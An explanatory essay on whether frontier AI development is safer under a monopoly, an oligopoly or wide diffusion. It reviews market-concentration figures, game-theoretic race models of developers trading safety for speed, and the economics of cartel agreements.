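# Is advanced AI safer in the hands of a few developers, one developer or many?

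## One, a few or many: what is being compared

At the end of 2026, three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, with Meta and several Chinese firms behind. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains systems at or near the highest capability of the day. People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree sharply on whether the world is safer with one frontier developer, a few or many. Some want to merge the leading efforts into a single project under public control. Others want the technology in as many hands as possible, because they think nobody could then use it to dominate the rest. Both camps expect AI to become transformative, meaning that it could change the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution.

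Under a monopoly, one actor, which may be a company, a state or a joint project, holds the leading capability. Under an oligopoly, a handful of actors hold it and react to one another, for example by releasing a model early because a competitor is about to release one. Under wide diffusion, many actors can obtain and run the capability, and no one can withdraw it. A company that publishes its model's trained parameters, called weights, has diffused the model, because anyone with the hardware can then run or alter a copy. Such a model is called open-weight. Selling access does not diffuse a model in this sense, even if a hundred million people buy it, because the company can still close any or all of their accounts.

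Economists use game theory to study how rivals behave in an oligopoly. Suppose two developers each decide whether to spend three extra months testing a model before release. If both test, each earns 3 units. If only one tests, it earns 1 and the other earns 4. If neither tests, each earns 2. Whatever the other does, a developer earns more by skipping the tests (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both skip. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own choice alone. Such an equilibrium can be bad for everyone involved, as it is here, since both would earn more if both tested. It also depends on the payoffs. If customers avoided untested models, so that a developer that skipped the tests while its rival tested earned 2 instead of 4, testing by both would also be an equilibrium.

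An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than whoever takes it. If a developer saves $10 million by leaving out a safeguard, and the resulting misuse costs strangers $50 million, the world is $40 million poorer. The Washington think tank CNAS, in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), sees room for such externalities especially in consumer products, where buyers know much less about the risks than sellers do. Rivals can also impose externalities on each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms mathematically. In the model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so a leader that pushes ahead risks the follower's income as well as its own.

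The hazard of such a disaster is the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened already. At a hazard of 2 per cent a year, the chance of getting through ten years unharmed is 0.98 to the power of ten, or about 82 per cent. At 1 per cent a year for twenty years, the chance is also about 82 per cent. Going slowly therefore helps only if it lowers the yearly hazard by a larger factor than it lengthens the dangerous period.

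### Four risks

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a catalogue of AI dangers by two researchers at the French Center for AI Safety, has three main headings: misuse by people, misalignment (systems that pursue aims nobody intended), and systemic risks, which include the concentration of power. Grey and Segerie treat races between developers as making all of these risks worse. For comparing different numbers of developers, it is more useful to separate accidents, misuse by outsiders, power concentration and conflict between states, because adding or removing a developer can affect each one differently.

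An accident, in the sense that matters, is serious harm that neither developer nor user wanted, and at the extreme a loss of control over the system. Suppose that each of *n* developers carries the same independent hazard *h*, and that a catastrophe at any one of them falls on everybody. The total hazard is then about *n* times *h*, so that four developers at half a per cent a year are as dangerous as one at 2 per cent. If *h* stayed put, fewer would always be safer. But a developer with rivals at its heels may test less, which raises *h*, and a developer with none may grow careless or secretive, since nobody outside can set its work beside another's. That raises *h* too. Much of the quarrel over accidents is a quarrel about which effect is larger. (Independence is doubtful as well. Developers use similar methods, and a flaw in one system may be present in the rest.)

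The clearest argument for having fewer developers is the risk that outsiders will misuse a model, for example to carry out a cyberattack or design a pathogen. An attacker needs only one supplier, so if ten developers sell similar capabilities, good safeguards at nine of them achieve little, and everyone's risk depends on the developer with the weakest precautions. Once a model's weights are public, as CNAS points out, anyone with enough skill can remove the safeguards altogether. The argument is not conclusive, because people who defend computer networks or make vaccines want the same tools.

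The risk of power concentration is a reason to prefer more developers. Power concentration means a small group gaining control over others that the others can no longer check, and a developer able to deny criminals access could also deny it to political opponents. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market for large AI models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) expected that if AI came to match people at any cognitive task, market concentration would turn into an "unprecedented accumulation of power" in the firms that control the AI, reaching well beyond the economy. A government might not be able to restrain such a firm. CNAS fears that a monopoly at any layer of the industry would weaken the state if the monopolist became too big to fail, but also that a decentralised market would make it harder to control access and agree on safety practices.

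The risk of conflict between states depends much less on the number of companies than on which governments back them. Ten developers in one country may look like a single threat to its adversary. A state that sees a rival about to gain a decisive advantage has reason to race, steal or sabotage, and perhaps to do worse. But a state with an unassailable lead might deter everyone. CNAS, writing from the standpoint of American security, wants the United States to stay ahead of China but concedes that trying to do so may fuel a race in which misuse and loss of control get less attention.

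### Counting developers

A standard measure of market concentration in economics is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of every participant. Four companies with 25 per cent each give 4 × 625, or 2,500, and a single company with the whole market gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number, which is how many equal-sized participants would produce the same index. Four equal companies have an effective number of 4, but if one has 70 per cent and the others 10 each, the index is 5,200 and the effective number is 1.9. American competition authorities treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

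Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to every layer of the AI industry, from the models down to the minerals in the chips. The effective numbers below follow from his figures.

| Shares of what | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 developers |
| Models released in 2023, by country | 2,977 | 3.4 countries |
| Models released in 2026 (to July), by country | 5,539 | 1.8 countries |
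| Use of models on one routing platform, July 2026, by provider | 1,149 | 8.7 providers |
| Cloud computing, by company | 1,410 | 7.1 companies |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips, by company | 4,174 | 2.4 companies |
| Advanced chip packaging, by company | 8,100 | 1.2 companies |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips, by company | about 10,000 | 1 company |

The same industry has twenty developers or fewer than two countries, depending on the unit. Someone who worries about a company seizing power will look at the first row, and someone who worries about war will look at the third. The country figure for 2026 is uncertain because it rests on only 23 models, so a single release moves a country's share by about four percentage points. The trend does not depend on that figure, because the index was already well above its 2023 level in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of the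 164 models in the 2025 sample and American ones 68. Those two shares alone give an index of about 4,040, which is equivalent to at most two and a half equal countries.

The figure of twenty developers calls for caution because Akimitsu's count gives every release in the sample the same weight. A laboratory that releases six middling models counts six times as much as one that releases a single model better than all of them. The sample also defines the frontier loosely, since it includes 164 "frontier" models in a year. The index measures who is publishing models, but for most of the four risks it matters more who has the strongest ones.

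The list is much shorter when developers are compared by capability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations into one score, with equal weight on knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. On 27 October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, and Anthropic led with 58. Google took the lead a day later with 59 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By mid-November Anthropic led again with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' page for *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second with 62 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), and Google was third with 61 (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The three companies were within about four points of one another.

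The order differs on other tests. On Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, Google held the first three places in the week to 22 November, with Meta fourth and Anthropic seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed OpenAI first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, from chip design to law. The three rankings have different leaders, but the leaders are the same three companies.

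It is less certain how far behind the other developers are. The best Chinese model on Arena was 22nd, 39 points below the top. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the leader about 56 times in a hundred, which is a fairly small gap. But Arena records what users like, and the gap is wider on harder work. In October the best Chinese model trailed the leader on the nine evaluations by 12 points, though it came first on one of them, as did a model from Meta. The field is therefore an oligopoly of three developers, with a few others close enough to matter and strong in some areas.

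### Why there are so few

Cost is the main reason so few developers train leading models. Training one takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, along with data and scarce specialists. A training run costs the same however many people use the result, so the developer with the most customers pays the least per customer and can best afford the next run. Korinek and Vipra found significant economies of scale and scope in these inputs, and concluded that they may push the market towards greater concentration. Developers also compete in the belief that whoever has the most capable general model will capture most of the market, according to *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), a critique of this style of development, and the compute requirement shuts most organisations out from the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that if the cost of a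 training run reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, that trend alone will leave frontier training in very few hands, whatever governments decide.

The record so far does not fit the theory neatly. When Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had passed it. Elon Musk's company xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter. But the sixteen had passed the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had since moved on to newer models and was again in first place. Catching up with last year's best model evidently costs much less than keeping up with this year's. It seems reasonable to expect many developers some way behind the frontier and only a few at it, and the scores of late 2026 fit that expectation.

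Even those few developers are not fully separate. One firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the specialised chips on which models train, and Akimitsu puts one company's share of the packaging step at 90 per cent. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace the ties between some 9,700 organisations. They found close and even circular relationships, such as one company investing in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. Private deals do not appear in such documents, so there are presumably more ties than the study found. A failure at a shared supplier could halt every developer at once, and three companies that depend on the same investors are a weaker check on one another than three unconnected companies would be. But a government that wanted to slow or inspect all the developers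 could do so more easily through these shared dependencies.

### Like with like

Arguments about the right number of developers often compare an ideal version of one structure with the actual version of another. A wise and accountable monopolist would be safer than three rushed companies, and a world of equal, well-behaved users would be freer than either, but neither ideal is available.

The monopoly people actually propose is a joint project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sets out a plan for an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, which would shift frontier training "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". According to the paper, this would be more bureaucratic than the market. China would remain outside the partnership, so there would still be two contenders by country, and they might keep racing with fewer people able to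 object on either side. The realistic oligopoly is the one just described, with three American companies that overtake each other within weeks, rivals in China and common suppliers. Wide diffusion in practice means open-weight models that trail the frontier. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis gave the best model with published weights a score of 32, against 58 for the leader. Spreading that capability does little to reduce the leading developers' power, but it may be enough for misuse if a model scoring 32 can already help someone do serious harm.

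## Four race models and what they say about the number of developers

How careful each developer is depends partly on how many rivals it has, and since 2013 several researchers have tried to study this effect with race models. A race model is a small game, written in equations, in which developers give up safety for a better chance of coming first. Racing here means developing faster than one would if rivals were certain to hold back too. Four of these models let the number of developers vary, with different results. In one, the danger is greatest with two developers. In two others, it rises as developers join. In the oldest, either result is possible, depending on what the developers know.

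All four models are about an accidental catastrophe that would hit the developers along with everyone else. Nobody has fitted them to the behaviour of real AI companies, so the reasoning behind the numbers is more useful than the numbers themselves.

### Only the winner's precautions count

The oldest model is from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with all values between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions don't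 affect this risk, because the race ends before they finish.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams do not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. If µ is 1, that can make up for any lack of skill, but if µ is 6, the skill gap between two teams is usually too wide to close this way.

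Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their budgets but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Beating a rival that would otherwise have won is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. Its AI also becomes more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*) if µ is less than *en*, and zero otherwise.

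When *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, *en* is 1 with two teams, so both take full precautions and the risk is zero. With five teams, *en* is 2.5, each team takes 40 per cent of full precautions, and the risk is 60 per cent. The risk rises because each team now wins only one time in five, and so expects to suffer less often from its own carelessness.

The result can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability *x* then chooses *s* = *x*/*K*, where *K* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1, and takes full precautions if *x* is above *K*. Only a team below *K* takes risks, and it wins only if all the others are below *K* too, which becomes less likely with every team that joins. When µ is at least *K*, the risk is *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ). At µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, that is 2.25/(3 × 36), or about 2.1 per cent, for two teams and 243/(6 × 7,776), or about 0.5 per cent, for five. The two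 risks are equal near µ = 3.8. Below that point five teams are riskier than two, and at µ = 1 the risk is 56 per cent for two teams and 72 per cent for five.

In the remaining case every team knows every capability. The strongest team always wins, and its safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At *e* = 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead takes a fifth of full precautions. Adding teams makes a narrow lead more likely, so the risk at µ = 6 rises from 8.1 per cent with two teams to 18.7 per cent with five.

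These figures also show the report's least expected finding, that information can raise the risk. For two teams at µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is zero if nobody knows anything, 2.1 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 8.1 per cent if everything is public. Knowing nothing is never riskier in the model than either kind of knowledge. But public information can be safer than private information. At µ = 1, the risk for two teams is 42 per cent if everything is public and 56 per cent if each knows only its own capability.

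*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) traces part of this finding to the assumption that the best score always wins. In its model of two competing states, a better score only makes victory more likely, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much more. With public information, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners. With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is riskier than private information only if decisiveness is above about 6. At that value, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 per cent of the time. When decisiveness is lower, public information makes the race safer.

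Late 2026 looks more like the public case than the others. Developers can tell from public test scores roughly where their rivals stand, though not what those rivals have yet to release, and the three leaders are within a few points of one another. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each additional team adds danger under these conditions. They recommended encouraging teams to merge, and thought that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations. But their race ends when one team wins, whereas the leading companies of 2026 have repeatedly overtaken one another and none has had to stop.

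### The least careful developer sets the risk

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumed that nobody drops out. Each of *N* players builds its own version of a technology, chooses how loosely to restrain it (*x*), and then competes with it. A looser version is stronger in the competition but also more dangerous. The technology destroys everyone if any player's *x* exceeds a threshold that nobody knows. *F*(*x*) is the chance that the threshold is no higher than *x*, so the risk to everyone is *F* evaluated at the highest *x* that any player chooses.

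Economists call this arrangement a weakest link. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good (something that benefits everyone, whoever pays for it) can equal the smallest individual contribution (weakest link) or the largest (best shot), rather than the sum. A city wall protects only as well as its lowest stretch, whereas one laboratory's vaccine can serve everyone. People have little reason to free ride, or leave the work to others, in a weakest-link case, because the total can't exceed their own contribution. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with volunteers and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

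In AI development, the low stretch of wall is the developer with the weakest precautions. Hirshleifer's optimistic result does not carry over, because a developer gains by being less careful than its rivals, whereas nobody who helps to build a wall gains by keeping a stretch of it low. If a player that is more careful than the least careful one loosens its restraints a little, its product gets stronger and the overall risk stays the same, since the least careful player sets that risk. It will therefore keep loosening them until it is no more careful than that player. Polborn shows that in any equilibrium where players do not randomise, all of them end up at the same level of safety, and the player that cares most about winning determines which levels can last.

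To calculate the level he puts the loss from a catastrophe at 1 and the value of winning at π. If π is 0.1, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. A player's chance of winning is *x* to the power α, divided by the sum of the same expression over all players, so α measures how sensitive the contest is to strength. If α is 3, a product that is 10 per cent stronger than a rival's beats it at odds of 1.33 to 1. If α is 30, the odds are about 17 to 1. A common level *x* can be an equilibrium only if

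(*N* − 1)/*N*² × απ/(1 + π/*N*) ≤ ε(*x*).

The right-hand side is the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when restraints loosen by 1 per cent. The condition requires the danger from a small loosening to outweigh the gain in the chance of winning.

The number of players affects the result mainly through the expression (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five. With more players, a slight edge is less likely to decide the outcome, so there is less to gain from it. The harm to each player does not shrink in proportion, because a player loses its own life however many others lose theirs. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead". Two is therefore the worst number of players. A single player has nobody to beat, so it stays in the range that is certainly safe.

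In his worked case, the risk rises in proportion to *x* and the winner's prize is 0.1. In a mild contest, with α at 3, the formula gives a catastrophe risk of 6.7 per cent for two players and 4.5 per cent for five. In a sharp contest, with α at 30, it gives 42 and 32 per cent. The figures for five players are too low, because the formula checks only whether a player would gain from a small loosening, and in a field of five a player may gain more from one big jump. Allowing for such jumps, the risk for five players is about 4.7 per cent in the mild contest and 38 per cent in the sharp one. Two is still the riskiest number of players, but in the sharp contest adding three more lowers the risk by only four percentage points.

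These figures all describe the best equilibrium. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because if everyone else has dropped all restraint, a player that keeps some weakens its product without protecting anyone. Hirshleifer argued that players in weakest-link games would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, and Polborn notes that the bad ones disappear if players move one after another. But if α is high enough, complete recklessness is the only equilibrium, however little the players value winning.

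The finding that two is the worst number of players also depends on how more players are added. Polborn adds them without changing π for the keenest player, but in reality a newcomer might value winning more than anyone already competing. If two players with a prize value of 0.1 are joined by three others, one of whom values winning at 0.2, his formula puts the risk in the mild contest above 8 per cent, which is higher than with the original two. His model also applies a single hidden threshold to everyone, so newcomers bring no dangers of their own. If each developer's system had a separate threshold, every additional developer would be another chance to cross one.

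### A fixed pool of resources

A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the number of developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm splits scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first. If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does.

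The model contains a critical market size, above which the chance of catastrophe is so high that achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Firms race even then, and an invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose the winner earns 10 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 30 if there is one. Achieving AGI then has a positive expected value only if the chance of catastrophe is below 25 per cent. Let that chance be 22 per cent with three firms and 27 per cent with four. The winner's expected value is 0.78 × 10 − 0.22 × 30 = +1.2 with three firms and 0.73 × 10 − 0.27 × 30 = −0.8 with four, so the critical size is three. Yet the fourth firm does better by staying in the race. If it leaves, the other three carry on and it faces a 22 per cent chance of losing 30, an expected loss of 6.6. If it stays, its expected loss from catastrophe is 8.1, but its one-in-four chance of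 winning is worth 0.73 × 10 ÷ 4, or about 1.8, which reduces the loss to about 6.3.

Dziuda gives the same explanation in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. She reasons that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well try to win. This would help explain why some heads of AI companies warn loudly about a technology they are hurrying to build.

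Such a trap can arise even with few firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race between two rivals with a "suicide region", where both deploy as fast as they can although they expect to lose by doing so. The region grows as the shared catastrophe gets worse. The threat deters neither rival, because one that holds back is still exposed to it.

The critical size also matters for what governments should do about chips and money. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, it also makes a catastrophe on arrival less likely, because the firms can spend more on safety as well as speed. Above that size, it makes a catastrophe more likely. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. On this account, rationing compute in a market already below the critical size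 could make it less safe.

### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race that starts when an AI has just learned to automate machine learning engineering and ends when an AI outdoes the best human scientists in every field. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calls this the takeoff period. Each laboratory decides what share of its compute to use for capability research. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers.

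In the model, safety knowledge builds up with time, so a slower laboratory knows more about safety at each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each dangerous level. In the main scenario the first effect is larger, so delay reduces the risk overall. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39, for example, corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

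Whether a laboratory accepts a month's delay depends on three quantities. It counts only the hazard that its own work adds. With *N* laboratories each contributing an equal part of the total, the benefit of its delay is *V*/*N*. Against this it sets the cost of waiting, a discount rate *r* of 0.25 per cent a month. It also loses ground in the contest for customers. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by *e* to the power κ (here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718). Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a month is worth about 8 per cent on the odds. If the laboratories are level, the loss from falling a month behind is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* as a fraction of what the laboratory stands to win. In Gan's notation π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize, and the remainder goes to all the laboratories equally. A laboratory therefore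 accepts the delay only if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the racing hurdle. Under a common rule, meaning one speed limit that binds every laboratory, they all wait together and none falls behind. They also take the whole hazard into account, so their hurdle is just *r*.

With two laboratories, the racing hurdle is 5.0 per cent a month, each laboratory puts 11 per cent of its compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With three, the hurdle is 8.3 per cent, the research share is 50 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. With four, the hurdle is 10.6 per cent and each laboratory puts the maximum of 95 per cent into research. They finish in under 15 months, with an 81 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would lengthen that period to 69 months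 and lower the chance to 6 per cent.

Gan took the assumed 75 per cent, the number of companies and the 18 months that three racing laboratories need from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose κ so that three laboratories would race at that speed. The model's results for two and four laboratories depend on that starting point. When he replaced 75 per cent with 25, the hurdle for three laboratories fell to 1.7 per cent a month, but they were still much more dangerous than laboratories under a common rule, at 25 per cent against 3.8. Surveys of AI researchers have lower medians, of 5 to 10 per cent, but those are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff. The calibration fails below about 12 per cent, because what laboratories lose by waiting and their neglect of others' losses are then enough by themselves to push them past the assumed speed.

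Gan's main case also assumes that the total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of laboratories, so four working at one speed are as dangerous as two. He also tried fixing the hazard per laboratory, so that each additional one adds its own. The hurdles for two, three, four and five laboratories are then about 7.5, 8.3, 8.0 and 7.5 per cent a month. Beyond three, each laboratory races slightly less hard, but the total risk keeps growing because there are more laboratories. Five laboratories race as hard as two would, and together produce two and a half times the cumulative hazard.

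### Why the answers differ

The table shows the chance of catastrophe, in per cent, for two to five developers. Each row depends on invented parameters, so sizes can't be compared between rows, and only the direction of change along a row is meaningful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model would add another row in which the chance rises with the number of developers.

| Model and setting | Two | Three | Four | Five |
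|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, no capability known (µ = 1) | 0 | 33 | 50 | 60 |
| Same model, each team knows its own (µ = 6) | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Same model, all capabilities public (µ = 6) | 8.1 | 11.8 | 15.3 | 18.7 |
| Polborn, mild contest (α = 3) | 6.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Same model, sharp contest (α = 30) | 42 | 40 | 39 | 38 |
| Gan, total hazard fixed at a given speed | 53 | 75 | 81 | 81 |

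Much of the difference between the models comes from whose precautions count, because that determines how much of the danger a developer notices when it cuts a corner. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a developer's carelessness matters only if it wins, and its chance of winning is one in *n* if nobody knows who is strong. In Gan's main case, each developer's carelessness counts for one *N*th of a fixed total. In both models, the danger seems smaller to each developer as others join. In Polborn's model, a player that goes beyond the common level raises the risk by the full amount, whether there are two players or fifty. Emery-Xu and colleagues examined cases between these extremes, in which the eventual loser's safety also affects the outcome. If neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, giving the loser's precautions the same weight as the winner's cuts the safety that each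 state chooses by 45 per cent, provided it was initially below the maximum. Each state leaves part of the work to the other, and its own neglect hurts it less if the rival wins.

The models also differ on how an added rival changes the gain from speed. In Polborn's contest the gain falls, since a slight edge over four rivals is worth less than the same edge over one. In Gan's it hardly changes: a month's head start is worth 2.5 per cent of its stake to one of two laboratories, 2.75 per cent to one of three and about 2.7 per cent to one of four. The hurdle in his main case doubles between two laboratories and four almost entirely because each laboratory notices a smaller part of the danger. Fixing the hazard per laboratory removes that effect, so the hurdle stays nearly flat. Gan's and Polborn's results are therefore closer than the table suggests. If a developer sees all the danger it creates,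 a third or fourth rival does not make it much more reckless.

The models also differ in what they hold constant when a developer is added. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues fix the industry's total resources, so a new firm leaves the others with less. Gan fixes the compute of each laboratory, so a new one adds to the total. Either assumption could fit a real newcomer. A company that raises new money and builds its own data centres is closer to Gan's model, though while the supply of advanced chips is limited, it must take some of those chips from others. A company that breaks away from an existing developer with part of its staff is closer to the fixed pool.

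Experiments might show which of the models' assumptions hold, but so far they have shown little about how the number of developers affects safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race between two developers and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind than when they were ahead. This agrees with the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which weak teams gamble. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) put agents built on seven AI models into similar races with two to five players. In each round a player could move one step safely or a step and a half unsafely, without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern depended on which AI model was playing. Some agents could recite the rules but still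 lost track of the score, so it is unclear what their choices show. Unsafe play in these games also endangers only the earnings of whoever finishes in front, so the games leave out the shared catastrophe that all four models depend on.

### One developer, and what the models leave out

In all four models, a single developer races least, because without a rival it has no reason to cut corners. In Gan's scenario, its hurdle is the same as under a common rule, and it runs a 6 per cent risk, compared with 53 per cent for two developers. But this agreement is largely built in, because developers in these models cut corners to beat rivals.

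The single developer in these models is also patient and well informed. Gan's condition can be used to calculate how impatient or mistaken it would have to be to lose its advantage. A lone laboratory would develop as fast as two racing ones, with the same 53 per cent risk, if its hurdle were 5 per cent a month. Its hurdle would be that high if it valued success a year from now at only about 55 per cent of success today, which would be strange in a company with a secure lead but less so in a government that expects a war. Underestimating the hazard twentyfold would have the same effect. Experts' estimates of the danger from advanced AI differ by more than that, and a monopolist has no competitor whose findings might correct it. Rivals can be wrong too, and in a race the least worried of them sets the pace. Still, much of the case for a single developer depends on its judgement.

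All four models leave out one reason for rivals to hold back. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may delay deploying a risky system in order to learn from a competitor's experience. If several firms wait for someone else to go first, deployment can come later than it would if they maximised their profits jointly. The opposite outcome, a rush to deploy, becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike, and the leading developers of 2026, which use similar methods, seem closer to the rush. This result concerns the timing of deployment, not the speed of research. The four models also end with the first catastrophe, so they leave out smaller accidents at one company that frighten the others into caution. In Gan's model, each laboratory picks one research share for the whole period, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*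 can change speed in response to each other.

Power concentration enters the model only through enmity, *e*. A team that fears what a rival would do with a powerful AI has a high *e*, which gives it one more reason to hurry. If the rival wins safely and then does what the others feared, the outcome still counts as free of disaster. By this measure, merging all the teams into one reduces the risk to zero, whatever the merged team does afterwards. Someone who worries mainly about domination could therefore accept every equation in the four models and still prefer several developers.

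The same goes for misuse, for a different reason. Polborn's players restrain themselves because they would die in the catastrophe they cause. A company whose model helps a stranger attack a hospital's computers has much less reason to hold back, because it may lose some reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, while the hospital bears most of the harm. The least careful developer still determines the risk, but most of the fear that made five players safer than two is gone.

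## How many rivals can keep an agreement

In the four race models, each developer chooses once how careful to be and cannot respond to what the others do. Real companies watch one another for years, so each can offer to hold back as long as its rivals do and threaten to race if they don't. Pacing, which means slowing capability work so that safety work can catch up, depends on such bargains. Economists have learned much about them from cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high or output low. All members gain if everyone complies, but each would gain even more by cheating while the rest comply.

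### Catching a cheat

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated this as a problem of information. Whether an industry has two firms or fifty, they earn the most in total if they act like a single monopolist, so they would nearly always like to collude. Industries differ in how well the firms can police an agreement. A member that secretly undercuts the agreed price takes customers from the others and earns more than they do until they find out and match its price. A cartel that is slow to detect cheating has to keep its price close to the competitive one, because a higher price would make cheating too tempting.

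Secret discounts tend to leak. If each customer who gets one brings a 1 per cent chance that a rival hears of it, the chance that a rival hears of at least one is 63 per cent with 100 such customers and over 99.99 per cent with 1,000. A firm that cheats on a cartel therefore does better to favour a few large customers. Cartels can most easily detect cheating on sales to governments, which often open sealed bids in public and reveal who offered what. Stigler predicted that collusion would always work better against buyers who report prices fully and truthfully.

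Usually the only clue to cheating is lost business, so Stigler calculated how much a cheat could take before the loss looked like more than bad luck. In a market with 100 regular buyers, of whom 95 per cent normally stay with their seller, a cheat with one rival can add about 3 per cent to its sales without arousing suspicion. With three rivals it can take about 4.3 per cent from each, or 13 per cent in all. With nine rivals the total is about 38 per cent. The total grows mainly because the cheat has more rivals to take from, since the loss that each will put down to chance hardly changes.

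### How patient the members must be

Detection takes time, and the cheat gains in the meantime. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, set out the standard condition for when cheating is unprofitable. Suppose *n* firms sell the same product, and every customer buys from the cheapest. If all charge the agreed price, each firm earns π/*n* per round, an equal share of the industry's profit π. A firm that slightly undercuts the others gets every customer for one round and earns almost π. The others then cut their prices to cost for good, and no firm makes a profit again. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger.

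The discount factor, δ, is what a unit of profit in the next round is worth today. An endless stream of π/*n* per round is worth π/(*n*(1 − δ)). Cooperation pays if this is at least the one-off gain from cheating:

π/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which gives δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

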